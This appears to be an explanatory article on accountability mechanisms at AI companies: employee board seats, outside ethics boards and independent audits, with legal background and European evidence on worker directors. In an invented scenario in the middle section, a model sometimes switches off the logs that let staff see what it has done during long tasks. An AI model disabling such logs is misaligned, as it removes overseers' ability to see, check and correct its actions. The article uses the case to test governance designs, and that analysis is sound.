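# Employee Board Seats, External Ethics Boards and Independent Monitoring at AI Companies

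## What are these three mechanisms, and where did the proposal come from?

Employee board seats, external ethics boards and independent monitoring are three ways for an AI company to answer to someone besides its own managers. An employee board seat puts a worker who is neither a manager nor an executive on the board of directors, which has legal authority over the company. An external ethics board is a standing group of outsiders that reviews the company's products or policies. Independent monitoring means that people the company does not employ check its conduct or systems, once or continuously. All three aim at accountability, which means that decision-makers must explain themselves to someone who can judge them and impose a consequence.

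The AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studied the social effects of AI, proposed the three mechanisms together in December 2018. The third of ten recommendations in *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) was that leading AI companies adopt all three, because ethics guidelines alone were not enough. Whittaker and colleagues added that outside experts should be able to audit important systems and publish the results.

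The recommendation is only a few sentences long and leaves open how many seats employees would get, who would choose the ethics board and what a monitor could demand to see. The ethics boards were to be "advisory", so a company could presumably ignore them. In their first recommendation, Whittaker and colleagues asked governments to give the agencies that already oversee fields such as health and education more power to audit and monitor AI in those fields, so they were not offering the three mechanisms as a replacement for law.

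### The scandals and protests of 2018

When the AI Now Institute (2018) announced the report, it introduced the recommendations with a list of the year's scandals. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to target voters, and Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. The report itself has many more cases. IBM's Watson system had produced unsafe cancer treatment recommendations, according to leaked documents, and the US immigration enforcement agency had altered a risk-assessment tool to recommend detention for every immigrant in custody.

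Staff were protesting too. Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce petitioned their employers to drop contracts with the immigration agency. Much of this depended on insiders leaking secret projects to journalists, because colleagues and outsiders could not object until they knew about them.

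Whittaker and colleagues concluded that internal governance at most technology companies was failing to ensure accountability. Google was their main example. After the Maven protests, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles, but the company named no body to oversee them. One principle ruled out technologies that contravene widely accepted human rights law. Within months, journalists revealed Dragonfly, which human rights organisations said violated that principle. Pichai defended the project as "exploratory". The report also cites an experiment in which engineers told to consider a professional code of ethics made decisions that did not differ observably from those of a control group.

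This is decent evidence that written principles do little when nobody enforces them. It is weaker evidence about "most technology companies", since most of the cases come from a few very big ones. It has little bearing on whether the proposed remedies would work, because boards and auditors could fail too.

Seven years later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provided a more systematic check by scoring the documents in which AI developers set out how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models. Most developers had documented no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. Only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and both scored 90%. The scores measure what companies have put in writing, so a developer with a working but unpublished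 committee would score badly.

### The Google walkout

A month before AI Now published its report, Google workers asked for a seat on the company's board. On 1 November 2018, some 20,000 workers in 50 offices walked out, according to the organisers' count in Engadget's *Google Walkout protest included 20,000 participants Friday* (2018). The New York Times had just reported on sexual misconduct by senior executives and the payouts that followed. The last of the organisers' five demands was for the chief diversity officer to report directly to the chief executive and for an employee representative to join the board.

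That representative was to hold the company to its promises on harassment, pay and discrimination. AI Now proposed a wider role for the seat, overseeing AI systems. Meredith Whittaker, first author of the AI Now report and co-founder of the institute, also led a research group at Google and, according to Fortune, helped organise the walkout. The report quotes the walkout's complaint about "unaccountable decision-making" at Google, words that Engadget attributes to her. So the recommendation is better read as the programme of people in a dispute with their employers than as the result of a study comparing ways to govern companies, though that doesn't make it wrong.

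Google conceded some points, such as making arbitration optional in individual cases of sexual harassment and assault, which employees previously couldn't take to court. It did not respond to the demand for a board seat, according to a tally a year later in the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019). By then Whittaker had accused the company of retaliation. She wrote that after Google disbanded an outside AI ethics council in April 2019, she was told to abandon her AI ethics work if she wanted to stay. Fortune (2019) reported that Google denied retaliating.

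### Who runs a company

The value of a board seat depends on what boards do. Most large listed American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, and it normally acts by majority vote. The holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director, with or without cause. The bylaws or the board determine how the chief executive and other executives are chosen. In practice, shareholders elect directors, directors hire and fire the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company from day to day.

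For AI Now's proposal, this means that a lone employee director has one vote among several, and by default the shareholders can take the seat away. A board can delegate its powers to a committee, but only directors may sit on it. A panel of outsiders therefore has only the power that the company gives it in some other way, such as by contract or in its certificate of incorporation (its founding document, also called a charter).

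Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and not for whoever chose them, so an employee director does not take instructions from staff. In a conventional Delaware company, directors may consider workers, customers or the public only as far as this also serves the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by rejecting it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

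Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, are public benefit corporations, a legal form Delaware created in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

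In a conventional company, directors who sell control must follow a process reasonably designed to get shareholders the best available price. In July 2026, a Delaware court held that this rule does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, because they have other interests to balance. Shareholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had sued over a rescue loan that could raise two lenders' combined stake from about 25% to about 85%. According to Cooley, the court dismissed the case partly because the shareholders had challenged only the search for better financial terms and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other interests.

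So the public benefit corporation form protects directors who put the mission ahead of profit, but does much less to make them do so. A director's decision about how to balance the two stands if it is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. The company's public benefit purpose does not give directors a duty to the public. To sue over the balance, shareholders must together hold at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company worth over $100 million, at least $2 million worth. The company must report on its mission at least every two years, but only to its shareholders, unless its own rules require publication. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out that no law requires an independent audit of the mission. It also describes a stricter clause in OpenAI's charter, which requires directors to consider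 only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security matters.

### The gap each mechanism should fill

The argument for employee directors is that the people who train and test a model know what it does before almost anyone else. Deccan Herald's May 2026 opinion article *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* makes a strong version of this claim, that these workers can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. This is plausible, and the leaks of 2018 fit it, though an engineer may know one project well and very little about the rest of the company. A board seat would let employees take some of that knowledge directly to the people who can replace the chief executive, without going through layers of management.

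Employees still depend on the company for their pay, and many believe in its products. Outside experts can bring independence and different values. Whittaker and colleagues cite a review of corporate statements on ethical AI, which found that the statements reserve ethical judgement for a narrow circle of experts and focus on how to build a system better, seldom on whether to build it. An ethics board could ask whether to build a system if its members come from outside that circle, but a panel of eminent AI researchers might not.

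In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett defines an ethics board broadly, as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. The examples vary widely in authority. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, whereas Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leadership.

Monitors are meant to check a company's claims against the facts. Directors and ethics advisers get most of their information from the company's managers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. If a manager reports that a model passed its safety tests, a board can act on that without seeing the tests. A monitor would ask for the results or rerun the tests.

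### Who can end the check?

The word "external" in "external ethics board" is a little misleading. The members come from outside, but the company sets up the board and can usually weaken it or shut it down. The company can usually do the same to an audit it invites an outside firm to carry out. Both are therefore internal accountability mechanisms, whereas external oversight comes from law, regulators or courts, and the company cannot end it. Whittaker and colleagues used the words in much the same way, listing all three of their proposals under "internal accountability structures".

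*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had made firm commitments to outside reviews of their compliance. Other developers promised reviews "as deemed appropriate", or only security audits. Even the firm commitments are in documents that the companies wrote themselves and can change.

A board seat for workers is internal if the company grants it, but not if German law guarantees it, because the company can't then abolish it. Other cases are mixed. In 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that, among other things, confirmed a safety committee's authority to halt a model's release. OpenAI agreed to those terms, but it can't drop them as easily as it could edit a policy on its website.

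### Four tests

Knowing who can end a check does not settle how much good it does while it lasts. Four tests make it possible to compare bodies as different as a works representative, a panel of philosophers and an auditing firm:

- Information: what does the body see, and does it depend on managers to show it?
- Independence: who picks its members, and who pays them?
- Power: can it publish what it finds, delay a decision or stop one?
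- Durability: can the company dissolve it, or let its contract lapse, after an unwelcome finding?

In an invented case, a developer plans to release a model on a Tuesday. On the Thursday before, a tester notices that during long tasks the model sometimes switches off the logs that let staff see what it has done. The tester's manager thinks the fix can wait until after the launch. The company has one employee director, an advisory ethics board and an outside auditor.

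The employee director may hear of the problem within hours, if the tester knows whom to call and company rules allow it. Co-workers chose this director, but the company pays the director's salary. The director can press for an urgent board meeting but needs a majority of the board to act. The ethics board meets four times a year and reads what the company sends, so it will probably learn of the logs after the launch. It could object in public, but the company might then shut it down. The auditor has the skill to confirm the fault, but its contract covered last month's version of the model, and the company decides whether to rehire it.

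All three could do their jobs well and the model would still be released on Tuesday, unless the chief executive or a majority of the board stepped in. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can intervene (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). At the invented company, the outcome would be different if the contract required the auditor to approve the final version before release and let staff report faults to the auditor directly. The tester's finding would then reach someone who could hold the launch. If the approval requirement were in the charter, managers could not remove it on their own over the weekend.

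## How would employee seats on an AI company's board work?

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that rank-and-file staff at any frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) have elected a director. Anyone designing an employee seat therefore has to work from proposals and company law. When OpenAI enlarged its board in July 2026, ahead of a possible stock market listing, it added the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

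The most concrete proposal went to the shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in June 2019, the summer after the walkout. CtW Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the board to nominate an "Employee Representative Director". Any current employee who was not an executive could serve. Staff would suggest names to the board's nominating committee, the committee would recommend one, the full board would nominate that person and the shareholders would vote. Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, attached the text to *Shareholder Proposal Submitted by the CtW Investment Group* (2020), a letter telling the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Alphabet meant to keep a repeat of the proposal off its next ballot.

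Under this design, a committee of existing directors chooses the employee director from employees' suggestions, without an election, and could pass over every critic of the company. The director's term would end if they left the company or became an executive, so managers could remove them by dismissing or promoting them. The board would then appoint the replacement.

### Who votes and who stands

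If only researchers and engineers vote for the employee seats, the voters know the models well, but the company loses the view of the people who handle complaints or sell to customers. Giving every employee one vote is simpler and harder to rig. But as the company grows, its sales and support staff may outnumber the people who test models, and some sales and support staff earn more when a product ships early.

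Data labellers, who write and grade the examples that models learn from, are a harder case. They often work for outside suppliers, so the developer may not have a list of them. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and 10,000 labellers. If each person had one vote, the labellers could fill the seat without any employee's support. A labeller in that seat could tell the board a lot about training data and working conditions, but probably nothing about the test results of an unreleased model. The company could instead reserve separate seats for technical staff, other employees and contract workers, if it is willing to give up three seats.

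The *Accountable Capitalism Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024), a bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren, defines "covered employee" broadly, including independent contractors, interns, fellows, volunteers and job applicants but excluding management officials. A company using this definition for a board election would presumably exclude applicants. The definition might still leave out most data labellers, because a supplier, not the developer, hires them.

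Executives should clearly be excluded as candidates, but it is less clear whether team leaders should be. The leader of an eight-person safety team may be the best-informed candidate in the company, but the other seven might feel they had to vote for their boss. A secret ballot run by an outside firm would reduce that pressure. Candidates could qualify by collecting, say, 50 colleagues' signatures, which would keep the nominating committee from filtering them.

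### Keeping the seat

A term of two or three years seems a reasonable compromise. With a one-year term, a new director would have to campaign for re-election before learning to read the accounts. After six years, a director might know little about how models are now tested. Voters, not the board, should fill any vacancy.

Protection from dismissal matters more than the length of the term because an employee director, unlike other directors, can lose a salary and unvested stock as well as the seat. A serious design would require an outside arbitrator to approve any dismissal during the term and for about a year afterwards, and would stop the director's manager from setting the director's bonus. Dismissal is a real risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, whom it accused of leaking information about its experiments, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Company Employees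 Should Unionize*. The researchers dispute the company's account, and the post describes the accusations as probably false.

### What the director sees and may repeat

Delaware law lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director, so an employee director would have the same legal right to information as the rest of the board. But boards do much of their detailed work in committees, and a majority could send every question about model safety to a committee that excludes the employee. The rules for the seat should therefore include a place on whichever committee reviews releases, and access to the test results themselves as well as management's summary.

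Colleagues can tell the director almost anything, but the director has to keep matters such as security weaknesses and merger talks confidential. In a listed company, passing unpublished financial results to colleagues who own shares could also lead to insider trading.

It would help to agree, before the first meeting, on what the employee director may tell staff. The director might be allowed to say which subjects the board discussed, explain a vote once the decision is public, and tell a worried tester that the board had heard their concern. If staff hear nothing, they can't judge whether to re-elect the director.

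### Loyalty to the company and to the voters

A director elected by staff still owes a fiduciary duty to the company, so the title "employee representative" is slightly misleading. If 80% of staff oppose a military contract, the director can tell the board so, and can warn that researchers will resign, because losing them would hurt the company. But the director can't vote no simply because most staff would. A director who concludes from the board papers that the contract is good for the company should vote yes, even though doing so would probably mean losing the next staff election. On staff pay, the director has a personal interest and would normally abstain.

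Safety questions can be easier for an employee director. One who reports that a model switches off its own logs protects the company from an expensive failure and does what the public and the employees who elected them would want. These interests conflict again when delay would cost the company a great deal and the harm from going ahead would fall mainly on outsiders. A director of a conventional company then has to tie the objection to shareholders' interests, but a director at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have to, because both are public benefit corporations.

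Warren's bill would impose a similar balancing duty on directors of every US company with more than $1 billion in annual gross receipts. This would probably ease the conflict more than any rule written for the employee seat, because it would change what every director has to consider.

### One seat out of seven

Suppose a board has seven directors, one of them elected by staff, and decides by simple majority. The other six can vote in 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which are equally likely if each director votes independently and is as likely to vote yes as no. The employee's vote decides the outcome only when the six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 combinations, or 31%.

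Real directors don't vote at random, so the power of an employee seat depends heavily on whom the employee replaces and how divided the rest of the board is. If four of the other six directors always vote together, they are already a majority and the employee director decides nothing. If the employee instead replaces one of those four, the bloc has three votes, and the employee casts the deciding vote whenever the other three directors all oppose it. That happens on every vote if those three always oppose the bloc, but on only one vote in eight, on average, if they vote independently at even odds.

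The same arithmetic works for several employee directors who vote together:

| Employee seats out of seven | Share of votes they decide if the others vote independently | Share they decide if the others vote as one bloc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 0% |
| 2 | 63% | 0% |
| 3 | 88% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

*What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) points out that, under laws that put workers on boards, a unanimous shareholders' side can always outvote workers who hold a minority of the seats.

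An employee director can also influence decisions by being present at board meetings, even when outvoted. Suppose the board is about to approve a release because a summary reports good test results, but the employee director knows that a tester has found a fault. If the director warns the board, four directors may still vote for the release. But one of them may ask to see the test, or the chief executive may decide that a week's delay is less trouble than the argument. The warning would also go into the minutes, making it harder for the other directors to claim that they relied on the managers' report in good faith.

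Supporters of worker directors have long argued that shared governance helps information move around a firm, as Jäger and colleagues note. If employees hold a single seat on an AI company's board, this flow of information probably matters more than the vote. The other directors can also take it away more easily, by settling matters privately before the meeting.

### What American law allows

Shareholders elect the directors of a Delaware company, so a staff ballot has no legal force by itself. But a company's charter can create a special class of stock whose holders elect one or more directors, as Anthropic's does for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A developer could issue one such share to a trust that must vote as the staff ballot directs. The other shareholders could not remove the employee director without cause, and they would need the trust's consent to take away the share's rights. To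 add this class of stock to the charter, the board has to propose the change and the shareholders have to approve it.

At some companies that means persuading the founders. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and insiders own nearly all of them. In April 2026 these shares had about 59% of the votes. The shares Alphabet gives its employees carry no votes, so Google's staff can't build up voting power from their pay.

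Labour law is a further obstacle. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids an employer to dominate or finance an employee organisation that deals with management over matters such as pay, grievances and working conditions. A management-run staff panel on workloads could easily break this rule. A panel that discussed only model evaluations probably wouldn't, though it might struggle to avoid subjects such as the size of the safety team. Jäger and colleagues go a little too far in writing that the Act bans workers from taking part cooperatively in corporate governance, since unions have negotiated board seats at Chrysler and United Airlines.

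The same Act protects groups that employees form themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, even two workers acting together over working conditions have some protection against dismissal. The blog's November 2026 list of aims for organised AI staff includes outside evaluators with the same access as employees and openness about how companies allocate computing power, but it doesn't include a board seat.

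### Two bills in Congress

Congress could override most of these obstacles. Under Warren's bill, companies above the $1 billion threshold would need a federal charter, and employees would select at least 40% of each company's directors, according to the news site Common Dreams. A company that failed to get the charter would no longer be treated as a corporation under federal law. Warren first introduced the bill in 2018, and its 2024 version went to a Senate committee.

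The Reward Work Act relies on stock exchanges for enforcement. The 2018 House text, published by GovInfo, would stop a company from registering its securities on a national exchange unless its employees, with one vote each, chose at least a third of its directors. A Senate version died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Reward Work Act* (2019). PolicyRisk, a site that analyses legislation, lists H.R. 8612, a House bill in the 2025–26 Congress with the same one-third rule. The bill would also ban companies from buying back their own shares on an exchange.

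On a seven-seat board, both thresholds come to three seats, because two would be only 29%. Three employee directors would need one other director's vote for a majority. The bills differ more in which companies they would cover. An AI developer could avoid the Reward Work Act by staying private, but Warren's bill would still cover it once its receipts were large enough.

### How shareholders voted

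Without such a law, supporters have had to put the idea to a shareholder vote. Their proposals at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would not have bound the boards even if they had passed, and none came close to a majority.

| Company and year | Request | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, 2019 | Nominate an employee as a director | 1.76% |
| Alphabet, 2021 or later | Put non-management staff on the initial list of candidates | 2.55% |
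| Microsoft, 2019 | Report on employee representation on the board | 4.42% |
| Microsoft, 2020 | The same report | Under 6% |
| Amazon, 2022 | Put hourly workers on the initial list of candidates | 22.2% |
| Amazon, another year | The same policy | 17.48% |

In 2019, Alphabet's shareholders cast about 11.6 million votes for the proposal and 647 million against. The SEC rule then in force let a company keep a similar proposal off the ballot for three years if the first had received less than 3% of the vote, and Cleary Gottlieb relied on this rule in its letter. PRI's *Non-Management Employee Representative Director at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page in an investor network's database of shareholder votes, contains the later, milder request.

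Founder control explains only part of the Alphabet result. If insiders held about the same share of the votes in 2019 as they do now, and all of them voted no, support among other shareholders was probably still below 10%. Microsoft has no founder with a majority of the votes, and its shareholders rejected a proposal that asked only for a report. They were more receptive to another social proposal at the same meeting, a request for a report on the gender pay gap, which got 29.55%, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2019). The board proposal did only slightly better when it came up again a year later, according to Microsoft.

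Amazon's totals look much better, but the request was weak. According to PRI's *Hourly Associate on Board of Directors at AMAZON.COM, INC*, supporters wanted the committee that picks new directors to include hourly workers in its initial pool of candidates. The committee could still have chosen someone else every time. One asset manager, Anima, supported the request partly because it didn't call for an employee representative on the board, according to the same source.

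A weak request can't be the whole explanation, because a proposal with almost the same wording got 2.55% of the vote at Alphabet. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, controlled only 12.3% of its stock in 2023, according to GeekWire's *Labor and union issues lead Amazon shareholder votes*. Investors were also worried about injuries in Amazon's warehouses. Oxfam America, the charity behind the 2022 proposal, centred its case on those injuries, according to ICCR's *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot*. Even so, a request for a report on warehouse conditions got 44% at the same meeting, twice as much as Oxfam's proposal.

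Shareholder proposals sometimes have an effect even when they lose. Amazon agreed to a racial equity audit after 43% of votes favoured a similar study in 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon shareholders narrowly approve pay plans for executives* (2022). Proposals for employee directors have never had that level of support at any of the three companies, so the boards have had little reason to offer a compromise.

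### The British alternatives

The UK Corporate Governance Code expects the boards of the listed companies it covers to engage with their workforce in one or more of three ways: a director appointed from the workforce, a formal workforce advisory panel, or an existing non-executive director whom the board designates to listen to staff. The last two are weaker than the first. The Code's rule is also much weaker than a legal right to a seat, because a company can do none of the three if it explains what it does instead and why that is effective.

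A panel can include a tester, a salesperson and a contractor, giving it a range of experience that no single director has. But it has no vote and sees only the papers the board chooses to share. In the United States, the labour law problem would arise as soon as management set up a panel to discuss working conditions.

A designated director has a vote and full access to board papers, and is already used to working with other directors. But the board chooses this person, who learns about the work second-hand and may not recognise a serious testing fault when a colleague describes it. An AI developer that refuses an elected seat might do best to combine a staff-elected panel with a designated director. The director would have to put the panel's concerns on the board's agenda, so staff would at least know whether the board had heard them.

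### Objections

According to the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft's board opposed the 2019 proposal, arguing that every candidate should meet the same standards and that it already received direct feedback from employees. The first argument has some force if staff elect someone who can't understand a balance sheet. But boards routinely recruit people for one kind of expertise. OpenAI's new director from BNY, for example, chairs its audit committee, and knowing how a model behaves under testing is at least as relevant to an AI company as financial expertise. Employee feedback often reaches directors through the managers whose decisions are in question.

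An employee seat could also lead to leaks, because the director would know about release plans and security flaws and would work every day among people who wanted to hear about them. The director would have the same duty of confidentiality as the rest of the board, and many engineers already know technical secrets that most directors don't. Leaks are still a practical problem, because the seat loses much of its value if the other directors suspect one and stop speaking freely.

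Defenders of shareholder control have a more basic argument, that shareholders have the best incentive to make a company grow because they get whatever is left after it has paid everyone else, and no contract can protect their share. Jäger and colleagues also describe the "hold-up" problem, in which investors put in less money because they expect workers with power on the board to take the gains as higher pay. One employee director on a board of seven can't do much to shift gains into pay, and the same economists found little sign of such damage in Europe.

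The argument is also about making a company valuable, whereas the case for an employee seat at an AI developer is largely about preventing harm to outsiders. But the public didn't elect the employee director either, and staff may care more about their jobs than about outsiders.

The hardest objection to answer is that employees with shares can gain from a fast release, just as investors do. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board that had fired him. A company could make the employee director give up any shares, but the voters would keep theirs. Letting contractors vote would reduce the problem, since fewer of them own stock. An elected director would be most useful when staff know about a danger that managers would prefer not to discuss, but staff who stand to make a lot of money from the release may well elect someone who votes for it.

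## What happens in countries where workers sit on boards?

Many European countries give workers a legal right to take part in governing their company, often by electing some of its board members. This right is usually called codetermination. Laws that reserve board seats for workers are very rare outside Europe, so most of the evidence on employee directors is European. Economists have studied quite carefully how these directors affect pay, productivity and investment. Far fewer researchers have asked whether they stop a company from harming the public, which is the main reason for wanting one at an AI developer.

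### The German rules

A large German company has two boards. The executive board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay, monitors them and can dismiss them, and company charters often require its approval for large investments. Workers elect members only to the supervisory board.

In Germany, the workers' share of board seats depends mainly on the number of employees. Workers get one third of the seats at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half at larger ones, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), a summary for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In coal, iron and steel, a stronger 1951 law gives workers half the seats at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and an additional neutral member chairs the board, according to the metalworkers' union IG Metall. At other companies, shareholders have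 the final say.

Germany's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) gives shareholders the final say when the board is evenly split. A company with between 2,000 and 10,000 employees has a 12-seat supervisory board, with six seats for shareholders and six for employees. If the two sides split six to six over closing a plant, for example, the board votes again. If the second vote is also a tie, the chair, who is on the shareholders' side, gets an extra vote, and the shareholders win seven to six.

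Electing a chair takes two thirds of the board, or eight votes. If nobody gets eight, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the employees' representatives choose a vice-chair, who has no extra vote. The shareholders' side can therefore always secure the tie-breaking vote if it stays united. The employees' side can win a vote only if a shareholders' representative votes with them or abstains.

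On a board of 12, only three of the workers' six seats go to ordinary employees. Two belong to trade union representatives, and one must go to a member of the executive staff.

Workers do have some power to delay the appointment of executives. An appointment takes eight votes in the first round, so the shareholders need two votes from the employees' side. If they don't get them, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a candidate. The full board then needs only a simple majority, and if that fails too, the chair can break a tie in a third vote. Dismissing an executive follows the same steps. Few people would want to start as chief executive after half the board had opposed them three times, so the shareholders have a reason to compromise early.

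The Act also gives employee members stronger protection than any proposal put to an AI company's shareholders. The company may not obstruct them or hold back their careers because of their work on the board. A member can be removed before their term ends only if three quarters of the employees they represent petition for it, and three quarters of the votes then support it.

### A natural experiment in Germany

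Until 1994, workers elected a third of the supervisory board at almost every German stock corporation, however small. Parliament then abolished this rule for small corporations founded on or after 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. The cut-off was a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

This gave economists two groups of very similar companies with different boards. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared West German corporations founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after. They used social security records for pay and company accounts for investment. As a check, they also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed. The reform altered the boards. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29.9% of the seats in the older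 group and 3.0% in the younger one.

Pay was about the same in both groups. After adjusting for differences between the workers, the economists could rule out a pay advantage of more than about 4% from having worker directors. They found no effect on pay inequality or profitability.

According to the hold-up argument, worker directors should deter investors, but the study found that corporations with them had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger. This estimate is uncertain because the margin of error for total fixed assets includes zero, and only the figures per employee are reasonably clear. The study is good evidence that worker directors don't cause investment to collapse, but much weaker evidence that they sharply increase it.

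Nearly all of these corporations had fewer than 500 employees, and workers had either a third of the seats or none. Giving workers half the seats might have different effects. *What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review by Jäger and colleagues, describes one study that found much lower stock market valuations above the 2,000-employee threshold and another, based on court decisions about individual companies, that found no effect. Companies don't cluster just below 2,000 employees, which they probably would if owners thought the extra seats were very costly.

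### Finland and Norway

Finland's law gives workers much less power, so it shows what can happen when employees are represented but can decide little. Since 1991, staff at firms with at least 150 employees have had a right to representation, but they negotiate its form with their employer. If the two sides can't agree, workers get 20% of the seats on either the board or the management team, whichever the firm chooses. Even then, they have no say over managers' hiring, dismissal or pay. In a 1992 survey, the most common arrangement was a place on the management team, where worker representatives almost never had a vote.

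*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared firms that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with firms that had 50 to 149, and followed both groups until 1997. After the law took effect, output per worker rose by about 7% in the larger firms relative to the smaller ones. The share of workers who left each year for unemployment or other non-work fell by about two percentage points. Workers were no less likely to move to another employer, and profit margins didn't change.

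The economists attribute the productivity gain to better information sharing. Nobody measured information sharing directly, so this is an inference from the design of the law and what participants said. The inference is reasonable, because the representatives had so few votes that it is hard to see how else they could have had an effect. But the margin of error on the 7% gain runs from almost nothing to about 13%. Finland was also in a deep recession, and fear for the firm may have made managers and workers unusually willing to listen to each other. Harju and colleagues compared firms within the same industries to allow for the recession, which helps but can't show what the effect would have been in normal times.

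In Norway, workers can claim board representation at firms with at least 30 employees. Christine Blandhol, Magne Mogstad and colleagues studied records of all Norwegian workers, firms and boards from 2004 to 2014, and summarised the results in a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. Workers who left a firm without worker directors for one with them earned 4% more than colleagues who left for another firm without them. When a firm's value added fell by 10%, wages fell by 0.9% at firms without worker directors and by 0.2% at firms with them.

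Worker directors don't appear to explain why the firms that have them pay more and protect wages better. These firms tend to be large and unionised, and such firms do both anyway. Once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for firm size and union membership, the advantage disappeared. The share of firms with worker directors jumps at the size where workers gain the legal right to board seats, with no matching jump in wages.

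The same problem makes simpler comparisons hard to interpret. Scarpino's *Economic Democracy at Work* found that labour received a larger share of value added at German firms with codetermination in 2023 and 2024, but those firms may differ in other ways. The problem would also affect comparisons of AI companies. A developer that voluntarily gave employees a board seat would probably already be more cautious than its rivals, so a better safety record would not prove that the seat was responsible.

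### Why the effects are small

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer similarly conclude from their review of evidence across Europe that codetermination has no effect, or a small positive one, on both workers and firms. They also compared ten reforms in European countries since the 1960s and found no detectable change in wage growth, productivity growth or national income, although country-level estimates are rough. Most managers seem comfortable with codetermination. In one survey, 76% of Swedish company directors viewed it positively and 5% negatively. In another, 71% of German executives opposed abolishing minority representation for workers, though executives were less keen on giving workers half the seats.

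The review offers three explanations for the small effects. One is that the laws give workers little power. Workers usually get 20% to 40% of the seats, and their representatives report almost no influence over strategy. Fewer than 5% of representatives in Finland thought they could affect strategic decisions. Elsewhere, representatives described managers settling decisions out of their sight before bringing them to the board. For an AI developer, this lack of influence is the most worrying finding in the review, because releasing a new model is a major strategic decision.

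Another explanation is that European managers consult their staff anyway, so a formal seat adds little. In a 2013 survey, 60% of managers at workplaces with formal representatives said the representatives had been involved in the most important recent decision. At workplaces without representatives, just under 50% said workers had been involved directly.

Finally, industry-wide wage agreements, strong unions and employment law may already do most of what worker directors could do. Jäger and colleagues consider this the most speculative of the three explanations, because studies haven't found larger effects from board seats where collective agreements cover fewer workers.

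The explanations lead to different predictions for the United States. If the reason is that employee directors lack power, one employee director at an American company would probably achieve little. If the reason is that European workplaces are already cooperative, a seat could have a larger effect in America. That effect could be good or bad, since the seat might also bring existing conflicts into the boardroom.

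In a newer study, Jäger and Schoefer report that introducing worker directors at large French firms in 2015 had similar results to those in Germany and Finland, even though French industrial relations are far more hostile. This is some evidence against the idea that cooperation fully explains the results. It doesn't rule out the explanation based on other labour protections, because collective agreements cover almost every French worker. Lack of power still looks like the best single explanation.

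### Tax, executive pay and misconduct

Pay and productivity are weak evidence of whether a company treats outsiders well. The research on that question is thin, but some of it is encouraging. *Board diversity and voluntary tax disclosures* reports that having worker directors leads large European multinationals to publish more about their tax policies, while the proportion of women on the board had no significant effect. But a company can be open about an aggressive tax policy. Vitols (2023) observed in *Board Level Employee Representation and Tax Avoidance in Europe* that research on tax avoidance had almost entirely neglected worker directors.

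Some evidence suggests that worker directors also make executives think further ahead. *Codetermination and CEO compensation* (Bigus, Grahn and Kieslich, 2026) concludes that codetermination in Germany creates longer-term incentives in chief executives' pay. An executive who has to wait years for a bonus has more to lose from a scandal, which is a reason to expect fewer scandals but not direct evidence that fewer occur.

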